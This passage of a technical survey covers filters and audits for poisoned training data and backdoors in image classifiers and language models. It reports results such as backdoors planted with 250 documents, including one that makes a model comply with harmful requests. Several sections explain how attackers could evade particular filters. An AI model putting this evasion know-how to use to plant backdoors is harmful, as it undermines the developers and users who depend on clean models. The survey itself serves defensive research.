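The strength of the trigger also affects whether a poisoned point has high loss early in training. In the earlier backdoor example, the poisoned point is (2, 0, 1) with the label −1, and the third coordinate is the trigger. Suppose all parameters start at zero, and the first step changes the weights by 0.01 times the sum of y · x over all five points and b by 0.01 times the sum of the labels. The genuine positives then have a margin of 0.11, the genuine negatives 0.13, and the poisoned point −0.10. The poisoned point has the highest loss because its other features look like those of a positive point. If the trigger coordinate is 5 instead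 of 1, the poisoned point's margin is 0.14, so it has the lowest loss. In both cases, the model can eventually fit all five points perfectly.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports two more backdoors with high losses. One was a partial backdoor, which works only on inputs from a chosen class. To create it, the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes and leaves their labels correct, so the trigger alone does not predict the target label. The other was Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. It needed only 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, and their average loss stayed above that of the clean images.

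The table shows how the two approaches would probably treat different samples.

| Sample | Loss early in training | Trimming high losses | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean sample | Falls steadily | Keeps | Keeps |
| Hard or rare clean sample | Stays high | Discards | Keeps |
| Very easy clean sample | Falls quickly | Keeps | May isolate and unlearn |
| Randomly flipped label | Stays high | Discards | Keeps |
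| Backdoor with a strong trigger and plenty of poison | Falls quickly | Keeps | Isolates and unlearns |
| Partial backdoor or Narcissus | Often stays high | May discard | Keeps |

A defender who does not know the attack cannot tell which end of the ranking to remove. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) presents BaDLoss, a method that looks for samples the model learns unusually fast or unusually slowly. It adds 250 trusted clean samples to the training set and records every sample's loss over 30 epochs. Each sample's losses form a vector, and BaDLoss measures that vector's average distance from the 50 nearest vectors of trusted samples. It discards the 40% of samples with the greatest average distances, then retrains the model.

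Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks in the training set at once, each with its own target class. The average attack success rate was 8%, compared with 64% for the other defences, which included ABL, spectral signatures and activation clustering. BaDLoss discarded 40% of the training data, but only about 8% was poisoned, so it removed at least 16,000 clean images. Alex and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as minor, but it might not be minor for a dataset with many rare cases.

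### Looking for patterns in the loss history

TellTale, the method that Gao and colleagues proposed, needs no trusted reference samples and does not assume that poison has a high or low loss. It works as follows:

1. Train a model normally and record every sample's loss after each epoch.
2. Drop the part of the record from before the validation loss levels off. In a 120-epoch run on CIFAR-10, this left roughly the last 30 epochs.
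3. Compress each remaining sequence with a small neural network to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves with different frequencies.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN and discard the samples that lie outside the main group.

For a sequence z₀, …, z_{T−1}, the transform gives one complex number for each frequency k:

Z_k = Σ z_t · exp(−2πikt/T).

The size of a Fourier coefficient is the amplitude of the wave, and its angle is the phase. For example, the sequences (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) have the same average, but at k = 2 the first has an amplitude of 0 and the second 0.4. The sequence (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) also has an amplitude of 0.4 at k = 2, with the opposite phase. TellTale transforms the compressed sequences, so its frequencies do not correspond exactly to how often the loss rises and falls.

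Without the Fourier transform, TellTale's true positive rate in one test fell to 83% and its false positive rate rose to 40%. The reason is not obvious, because the transform alone multiplies the distance between any two sequences by the same constant. The transform's benefit may come from treating amplitude and phase as separate measurements, or from how the new distances compare with DBSCAN's fixed radius.

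The table compares TellTale with confusion training and ASSET on CIFAR-10. ASSET uses trusted samples to train a model that has low losses on clean data and high losses on poisoned data. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Training data | TellTale | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 96%, 0.6% | 12%, 8.3% | 91%, 1.5% |
| Partial backdoor | 98%, 0.5% | 97%, 2.4% | 73%, 37.5% |
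| Qi and colleagues' blended attack | 95%, 2.0% | 93%, 4.9% | 65%, 24.6% |
| No poison | –, 1.2% | –, 6.6% | –, 37.0% |

TellTale also worked on audio and text. Unlike filters that compare samples within a class, it can work without classes, because every trained model has a loss. In a test with a model that estimates age from photographs, it found all the poisoned images and flagged only 0.04% of the clean ones.

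### Training a backdoored model on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that it is easier to train a model to recognise the backdoor than to train a clean model on poisoned data. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model that knows the backdoor and little else, then uses it to find the poison. It ranks samples with a loss called reverse cross-entropy:

C · (1 − p(y|x)),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), has no upper limit, but this loss always lies between 0 and C. HARVEY treats a sample as suspicious if its loss is below C/2, which means the model gives its label a probability above 0.5. The defender does not have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

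HARVEY has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the data with the lowest losses as suspicious and the other half as clean.
2. Start a new model and repeat the following for 20 rounds. Train it on the suspicious samples for ten epochs, then maximise its loss for one epoch on the supposedly clean samples that it classifies correctly. Split the full dataset again at C/2, and use the half of the suspicious samples with the lowest losses in the next round, along with a few samples from any class that has almost disappeared.
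3. Use the model from the first round to recheck the final suspicious set. By the last round, the model flags most of the target class, including its clean samples, so the earlier model is better at picking those out.
4. Train the final model from scratch on the samples that remain.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. After filtering, every attack in the main comparison succeeded less than 2% of the time. With the larger of two networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence.

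HARVEY still discards many clean samples. In the patch test with that network, it caught all 5,000 poisoned images but also removed almost 4,000 clean images, about 9% of the total, so only 56% of the images it discarded were poisoned. The six attacks did not include Narcissus or a partial backdoor, which might be difficult for HARVEY because the first stage assumes that poison has a low loss.

### Dropping samples with isolated gradients

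A sample's gradient can reveal attacks that its loss does not. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that some of the poisoned images in targeted attacks, including gradient matching, were unnecessary. They searched for the smallest group of poisoned images that could make an attack succeed by itself, and called those images effective poisons. Only about 8% of 500 gradient-matching images were effective when the defender trained a network from scratch. In a different attack, where the defender trained only the last layer of an existing network, about 90% of the poisoned images were effective.

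High loss and low confidence were poor indicators of effective poisons. During training, these poisons could lie inside the attacker's chosen class, inside the target's class, or between the two. Filters that removed the samples with the lowest confidence or highest loss discarded many clean images and missed much of the effective poison, so monitoring the decision boundary would probably have failed too.

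The poisons' gradients were more distinctive. An effective poison's gradient moves away from the gradients of its class and towards the target's. The poisons start as different images, so their gradients also do not closely resemble one another, and after a few epochs most effective poisons are isolated in gradient space.

Their filter, EPIC, removes isolated samples while the model trains:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
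2. In each class, calculate every sample's gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which is much cheaper than calculating the full gradient.
3. Choose representative samples, called medoids, so that every sample has a gradient close to that of some medoid.
4. Assign each sample to its nearest medoid.
5. Discard every medoid that has no other sample assigned to it.
6. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 5 every few epochs.

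To choose the medoids, EPIC starts with an empty set S and repeatedly adds the sample that most increases

F(S) = Σᵢ max over j in S of (c − ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖),

where gᵢ is the gradient of sample i and c is a large constant.

Suppose the gradients in a class are single numbers: 1, 2, 3, 10 and −6. With three medoids, EPIC chooses 2, 10 and −6. The samples at 1 and 3 join the medoid at 2, so EPIC keeps all three. It discards 10 and −6 because each is alone in its cluster, even if 10 is poison and −6 is just an unusual clean sample. With a fourth medoid, EPIC would also discard either 1 or 3. Using more medoids removes more poison but also more clean data.

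The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope is an improved version of the convex polytope attack, and Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching.

| Attack | Layers trained | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | All, from scratch | 79% | 12% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
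| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye polytope | All, from an existing model | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

EPIC barely reduced accuracy when the network already had good features, but lowered it by four to six points when training started from scratch. Choosing fewer medoids makes this drop smaller. Against gradient matching, setting the number of medoids to 10% of the data gave 92.5% accuracy and an attack success rate of 2.3%. At 30%, accuracy was 87.1% and the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time. Spectral signatures gave 93.0% accuracy, but the attack succeeded 10% of the time. In a shorter training run, Deep k-NN reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%, as expected for poison that does not cluster around its target.

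Yang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the training loss with EPIC stays close to the loss from training on all the data. The proof does not cover how much poison EPIC removes.

### What these filters need and what they discard

All these methods require the defender to control training, and most require considerably more computation.

| Method | What the defender has to provide | Computation |
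|---|---|---|
| Loss trimming | The share of samples to keep | Several training runs |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The loss threshold and the share to isolate | About 8% more time |
| BaDLoss | 250 trusted samples and the share to discard | 30 epochs, then retraining |
| TellTale | Validation data and clustering settings | A full run, then retraining |
| HARVEY | Training settings, but no estimate of the poison | About 80% more time |
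| EPIC | The number of medoids and the warm-up length | About 13% to 41% more time |

The percentages come from tests on CIFAR-10 and would differ for other models. Methods that track losses over many epochs are hard to apply to large language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once.

Hard clean samples cause many of the false positives. Gao and colleagues found that the trained model had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that TellTale wrongly flagged in two tests. As with neighbour-based filters, some of these images may have been rare but correctly labelled. Filters that flag low-loss samples can instead mistake very easy clean samples for poison.

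Very small amounts of poison make the trade-off worse. TellTale caught 24 of the 25 Narcissus images but also discarded about 300 clean ones. If ABL isolated its usual 1% of the same dataset, at least 475 of the 500 isolated images would be clean, and ABL would then train the model to misclassify them. HARVEY's first stage would select 25,000 images, so the poisoned ones would make up at most 0.1% of the data used to teach the next model the backdoor.

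### Attackers who plan for these filters

Few of these tests used poison designed to evade the filter being tested. TellTale did well against Qi and colleagues' blended attack, but they designed that attack to hide poison in feature space, not in the loss history. Zhao and Wressnegger tested an attacker who submits many copies of one clean image, hoping that HARVEY will learn to recognise the copies instead of the trigger. The backdoors still worked less than 3% of the time, though accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%. An attacker might instead use a weak or partial trigger to keep the poison out of the first suspicious set.

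To evade EPIC, an attacker needs effective poisons with similar gradients. Yang and colleagues argue that designing such poisons would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this. An attacker might avoid that computation by submitting each poisoned image twice. Two identical images have the same gradient, so in the example above, a second sample at 10 would join the first and EPIC would keep both. As with outlier filters, removing exact duplicates might not be enough to prevent this.

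Attackers could also try to make the loss on their poison resemble the loss on clean samples. In the backdoor example, a trigger value of about 4.8 gives the poisoned point a margin of 0.12 after the first step, between the margins of the genuine positives and negatives. A real network is much less predictable, but an attacker could train a substitute model and adjust the trigger until the poison's losses match those of clean samples. Li and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the loss high could defeat ABL, but knew of no way to do this without controlling the training process. Later results on partial backdoors and Narcissus suggest that an attacker can do it by changing only the data.

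## Filtering poisoned text for language models

A classifier has a boundary between each pair of classes, but a language model that generates text has no single boundary to monitor. It picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and many answers are usually acceptable. Its training data often has no labels either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of instructions with written answers. A filter therefore can't check which side of a boundary a document lies on, or whether its label matches those of its neighbours.

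Text filters use other measurements instead:

- how improbable the text is according to a language model;
- how far its embedding, a vector representing its meaning, lies from those of other texts;
- the gradient it produces during training;
- the verdict of another language model that reads it.

The usual measure of improbability is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

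where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random characters have a very high one.

### How 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that planting even 0.1% would be unrealistic. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

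Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size.

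The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

This makes the base-rate problem far worse than in the earlier example of 1,000 poisoned samples in a million. If clean documents had the same average length, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 1.5 million clean documents, or more than 6,000 for every poisoned one. Even if the filter caught every poisoned document, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.00016% for half of the flagged documents to be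 poisoned.

No one could review 1.5 million documents by hand, but a developer could discard them automatically and still have 99% of the data. Since 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. However, an attacker who expected the filter could plant more. If the filter removed 95% of the poisoned documents, planting 5,000 would still leave 250.

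Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so adding clean data does not reliably protect against this kind of poisoning.

These experiments covered only simple backdoors, and the largest model was small by current standards. The pretrained models also didn't get the full safety training that developers give models before release. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

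### Perplexity filters and ordinary cleaning

A defender can set a perplexity threshold the way some outlier filters do, at a high percentile of the scores of known clean samples. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for documents that a model looks up while answering a question, but the same approach would work for training data. One of its scores compares the perplexity of two parts of a text. If both parts have high perplexity, the difference can be small, so the method adds a second score to catch such cases.

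A filter like this would probably have found the gibberish documents, because they contained long runs of tokens drawn at random. It would be much less useful against poison written in fluent English. It would also flag some harmless material, such as poems, tables and text in rare dialects.

Developers already filter web text before training on it, but mainly to remove spam, badly formatted pages and other low-quality material. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed these filters, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages because they removed most pages of this kind, poisoned or not.

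Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and similarly unnatural poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. This is to be expected, since a good rewrite changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning.

A writing style used as a trigger can evade perplexity checks too. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a prompt much less probable. On one of four datasets, it stopped most backdoors triggered by an inserted word or sentence. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, there was no odd word to delete, and the backdoor still worked more than 92% of the time on all four datasets.

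### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that classifies each sample as suspicious or not. It can use the meaning of a text, which perplexity largely does not measure, but its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a judge in a system where several computers train together on answers that they generate and share. An attacker in the group can submit poisoned answers. The system gives zero reward to any answer the judge labels malicious, whatever its score on the task. In one attack, the judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it had to decide immediately, but only 3.75% when it was instructed to reason first. The test used 100 poisoned answers for each attack, and the judge assessed each one four times. Reasoning takes more computation, which is practical for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but much less so for hundreds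 of millions of web pages.

False positives are a problem for judges as well. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested their judge on a published backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. The judge caught all the poisoned samples but also flagged 6% of the others. Some of those contained objectionable material unrelated to the backdoor, so discarding them may have done no harm. On a separate clean dataset, the judge flagged 7.8% of the samples, which would be 3,900 in a set of 50,000.

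Poisoned samples can be easier to identify when the defender checks for something specific. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for models that summarise documents. It first looks for training samples with an unusually strong influence on the model. Other models then check whether the summary in each of these samples has the opposite sentiment to its source document, or states facts that the document doesn't support. The defender uses clean data to choose the threshold for factual consistency. The defence doesn't require knowing what the attacker wants, but it only works when there is a trustworthy source to compare the text with, and most web pages have none.

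With captioned images, a filter can also compare each image with its caption. *TraceGuard* uses six measurements of how images and captions relate to their neighbours, which phrases recur across the collection, and what changes when part of a caption is erased. In 19 tests, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones, without training the model it was meant to protect. All the tests involved models that handle images, so they don't show how well such a filter would work on text alone.

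### Crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Some companies fine-tune their models on conversations that users submit or have with a chatbot, which gives attackers an easy way to add poisoned samples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, published in September 2026, studied poison that looks like ordinary exercises but makes the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. With 50 poisoned samples, the share of training questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose to as much as 3.7 times its usual level. The model's performance on its task changed little, so routine tests would probably not have revealed the attack.

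In the filtering test mentioned earlier, with 100 poisoned samples among 5,140, the researchers applied three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) to the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They also had a language model judge each question and answer, making ten configurations.

They compared the filters by F1 score. If P is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned and R is the true positive rate, then

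F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if both P and R are high. A filter that flagged all 5,140 samples would have an R of 1, but its P would be about 0.02 and its F1 about 0.04.

| Filter | Poison caught | Flagged samples that were poison | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, answers | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.378 |
| CVDD, questions and answers | 14.3% | 13.6% | 0.139 |
| DATE, questions | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
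| Language model judge | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.024 |
| SIK, answers | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Five other configurations | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The paper says most configurations found no poison, but in its table exactly half found none. Three of the others did no better than random selection, in which about 2% of the samples would be poisoned. Even the best filter missed more than 60% of the poison, which probably left enough in the data for the attack to work.

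The judge did poorly because each poisoned sample met the criteria it was given: the sample suited the task, answered the question, and respected safety and privacy. The samples did harm only through their combined effect on the model. The filters also used only the text. Checking whether one account, or a group of related accounts, had submitted many similar samples might have revealed more.

### GradSentry

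Zhao and colleagues' own method, GradSentry, measures how each sample would change the model. They found that poisoned samples tend to push the model's weights in many directions at once, while a clean sample's push is mostly concentrated in a few. GradSentry works as follows:

1. For each sample, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the model's last layer. This layer turns the model's features into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the gradient is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each feature. To save time, keep only the first eighth of the rows and columns.
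2. Find the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Each one measures the strength of the gradient in a particular direction.
3. Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16 to get the shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculate the normalised entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16. It is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
4. Plot a smooth curve of how common each entropy value is in the dataset. Set the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If there are not two clear peaks, use 0.7.
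5. Discard the samples above the threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest.

For example, with four singular values instead of 16, the divisor is log 4. A sample with the values 97, 1, 1 and 1 has an H of about 0.12. A sample with the values 8, 4, 2 and 2 has shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and an H of 0.875. At a threshold of 0.7, GradSentry would keep the first and discard the second.

GradSentry scores each sample separately and uses the other samples only to set the threshold, so it doesn't depend on the poison forming a cluster. This should help when poison is too rare to form one, or so common that the clean samples look like the outliers.

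Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using four question-and-answer datasets. They tried four backdoors on each dataset and poisoned 10% of the data. Without a filter, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 tests, and none of the backdoors worked after fine-tuning. It also caught every poisoned sample when they varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%.

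The next table gives GradSentry's F1 score in these tests, then the share of samples that GradSentry, GraCeFul and CUBE kept when there was no poison. GraCeFul clusters gradients, and CUBE clusters the model's internal features.

| Dataset | F1, 10% poison | GradSentry kept | GraCeFul kept | CUBE kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 0.70–0.73 | 89.4% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.998–0.999 | 99.9% | 95.7% | 66.2% |
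| CoQA | 0.996–0.997 | 99.9% | 77.6% | 56.8% |
| Natural Questions | 0.97–0.98 | 99.4% | 91.7% | 91.2% |

On WebQA, between 42% and 46% of the samples that GradSentry flagged were clean. GraCeFul had a better F1 score there, about 0.94, but missed over 10% of the poison. When a backdoor needs only a few poisoned samples, catching all of them is probably worth discarding more clean data.

All four backdoors added the same malicious phrase to the answer, telling the user to click on a link. Every token in an answer can add another direction to the gradient, so a longer answer can have a higher entropy even if it is harmless. Correct answers in these datasets are usually short, and the added phrase made the poisoned ones longer. Length may therefore explain part of the result, and the published tests do not rule this out. Poison that replaced one short answer with another might be much harder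 to detect.

The best threshold also depends on the model. It was about 0.70 for some models and about 0.80 for others, so using 0.7 when there are no clear peaks could discard many clean samples for a model in the second group. The choice of layer matters even more. When Zhao and colleagues used gradients from middle layers, the automatic threshold often flagged nearly the whole dataset.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how GradSentry worked and added ordinary text to the poisoned questions and answers to make their gradients look normal. GradSentry still caught all the poisoned samples. However, the attacker kept the same malicious phrase and did not adjust the samples to reduce their entropy directly. They acknowledge that a stronger attack of this kind remains untested.

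The experiments also covered only fine-tuning. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so 155 million documents would take a single processor 36 to 90 days, and probably longer because web pages are longer than the questions tested. A large developer could spread that work over many processors. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. GradSentry discarded an average of 2.8% of the clean samples, which would be over 4 million of the 155 million documents, and there is no evidence yet that it would find 250 poisoned documents in a set that large.

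### Tracking where data came from

In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported a poison whose effect survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on the whole dataset, and audits of the trained model.

Government agencies give similar advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, warns developers who use web-scale data that "one cannot simply assume that these datasets are clean". It recommends checking data for malicious material before storing it, as far as possible, and keeping the following records:

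- the origin of the data and every change to it, in a signed log that people can add to but not alter;
- a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data;
- a digital signature from the person responsible for each revision.

These records address a different weakness from the filters. Hashes would stop the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M, because a replaced image would not match the hash of the original. But if the data was already poisoned when the developer recorded its hash, the hash will still match. Records of origin are useful here, because once someone finds one poisoned sample, the developer can trace and remove others from the same source.

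NSA also suggests asking suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such certification gives no protection against poison the supplier has not noticed. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from an organisation that publishes software security standards, notes that records can be false or incomplete, and that an inventory of data and models blocks nothing unless someone checks it before training.

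OWASP recommends filters too, with two thresholds. The developer discards samples that look extremely unusual and investigates those that look moderately unusual, which may reveal the source of an attack. OWASP acknowledges that careful attackers can evade such filters. It also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison, but the experiments with 250 documents cast doubt on this, at least for backdoors.

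### Removing duplicates and auditing the model

Removing duplicates is a standard step in preparing web text, but it does little against poisoned documents that differ from one another. Graf and colleagues found that it made no difference to how much of their poison survived. The 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments also shared only the trigger. A search for recurring phrases might find a shared trigger, but a collection of 155 million documents contains a vast number of harmless phrases that appear a few hundred times.

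An audit looks for bad behaviour in the trained model instead of poison in the data. Ordinary performance tests rarely reveal a backdoor, and trying inputs close to the trigger may not either. When Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their triggers, the models usually responded normally.

Draganov and colleagues audited models trained on poisoned data that had escaped detection, using several methods. In one, they asked the model direct questions about its preferences, and another language model read the answers. It found something odd in every evaluation of a model whose poisoned behaviour was always active, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The audit did substantially worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many turns, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one in either case. Draganov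 and colleagues suggest that auditors who can see inside a model may do better, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

Later training can weaken poison that the filters and audits miss. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean instructions left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 709 million. Their poison made models favour one company over another and had no trigger, so a backdoor that relies on one might last longer. The AI Security Institute has called for more research on defences, since poisoning a larger model does not appear to take more poison.

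## What can be proved about detecting poisoned samples

Most of the filters described so far stopped some attacks and failed against others, especially when the attacker anticipated the filter. Mathematical results can show whether a better filter is possible, which experiments like these can't, but each result depends on assumptions about the data, the attacker or the training method.

### A limit on tests of single samples

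Let P be the distribution of clean samples and Q the distribution of poisoned ones, with labels included. A filter that judges samples one at a time flags every sample in some set A. Its false positive rate is P(A), the probability that a clean sample falls in A, and its true positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that any set can have:

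TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since the filter's set is one of those in the maximum,

true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Randomizing a filter's decisions doesn't help. If a filter flags sample x with probability t(x), its flagging rate on Q minus its rate on P is Σ t(x) · (Q(x) − P(x)). This difference is largest when the filter always flags samples that are more common in Q and never flags the others, which means flagging a fixed set.

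If the distance is 0.1, a filter with a false positive rate of 5% can catch at most 15% of the poison. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of a million samples are poisoned, it would miss at least 850 of the poisoned samples. Even a filter that discarded half of the clean data could catch at most 60% of the poison.

The distance also depends on what data the filter is given. If an attacker flips the labels of randomly chosen emails, the distance is 0 for a filter given only the text, but large for one also given the labels, provided that genuine labels are reliable. Converting samples into features or scores can never increase the distance, but it can still help in practice, because the defender doesn't know P or Q and has to estimate how they differ.

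### Noticing an attack without finding the samples

A test on a whole batch can detect poisoning even when tests on single samples can't reliably identify the poisoned ones. Suppose 5% of clean samples and 15% of poisoned ones fall in some region. A clean batch of 10,000 has about 500 samples there, with a standard deviation of 22. If 1,000 samples are poisoned, the expected number rises to 600, more than four standard deviations above normal. A batch alarm, such as one based on margin density, would almost certainly detect the increase. But about 450 of those 600 samples would be clean, and discarding all 600 would still leave about 850 poisoned samples in the batch.

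A larger batch makes it easier to detect that poisoning has occurred, but not to identify which samples are poisoned. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, the expected excess of flagged samples is 10 in a batch of 10,000, too few to notice. In a batch of a million, the expected excess is 1,000, compared with a standard deviation of about 218. At a 5% false positive rate, the test still catches at most 15% of the poisoned samples.

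Comparing samples with one another can overcome the limit if the poisoned samples depend on each other. Suppose an attacker picks one clean sample at random and submits 100 copies. Each copy has the same distribution as a clean sample, so no single-sample test can beat chance, but a search for duplicates finds them all. Filters that look for clusters or a shared trigger rely on the same kind of dependence. Comparison does not help if the attacker draws each poisoned sample independently from Q, because the other samples then provide no information about whether a given sample is poisoned.

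Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved a more hopeful result for a defender who has a clean version of the dataset. For a given input, their test lists the labels that are plausible under the clean data and those that are plausible under the suspect data, and flags the input if the lists share no label. If the two datasets are independent and both clean, the test flags an input with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)² at an error level of ε, or 9.75% when ε is 0.05.

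Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on a triggered input if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean data but the only plausible label under the suspect data. The lists of plausible labels under the two datasets then cannot overlap, so detection follows almost directly from the definition. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the test missed 1.4% of triggered images and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. These were new images, not training samples, and the defender had the original dataset for comparison. The test is therefore better suited to checking whether someone has tampered with a trusted dataset than to cleaning an unknown one. They leave open whether poisoned data could have the same distribution as clean data.

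### Backdoors and natural features

Without a clean dataset for comparison, a defender may be unable to tell a trigger from an ordinary pattern. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". They also found that a trigger can exist without poisoning, since adding a tennis ball to another picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

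Researchers have argued that detecting backdoors is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. The same photos of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from honest photographers, and a filter that uses only the images would have to treat both cases alike. This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, but it explains why every filter needs some assumption. The spectral signatures defense, for instance, assumes that poisoned samples separate from clean ones in feature space, and attackers have learned to prevent that.

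Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on samples with a given feature when exactly k other training samples have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such sample. If 500 poisoned images raise the margin for the attacker's label from −2 to 4, the average strength is 0.012 per image. A working backdoor must be strong at some point, because it has to move the model from rejecting the attacker's label to choosing it. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger itself.

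Khaddaj and colleagues train many models on random parts of the dataset to estimate how much each training image raises the margin of every other image. Poisoned images should raise one another's margins, so the method searches for the group with the largest mutual effect. They proved that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the search is limited to groups of the right size, the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap, and the estimates are accurate enough. But finding the group can take far too long, and the defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned. The practical version therefore uses an approximate search over several sizes and usually discards the 10% of images with the highest scores.

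In eight tests on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Each test required training 100,000 models.

The assumption initially failed in one test with 5% poison. Half of the poisoned images were enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training the models on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but a real defender might not know to change this setting.

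### When filtering and robust learning are equivalent

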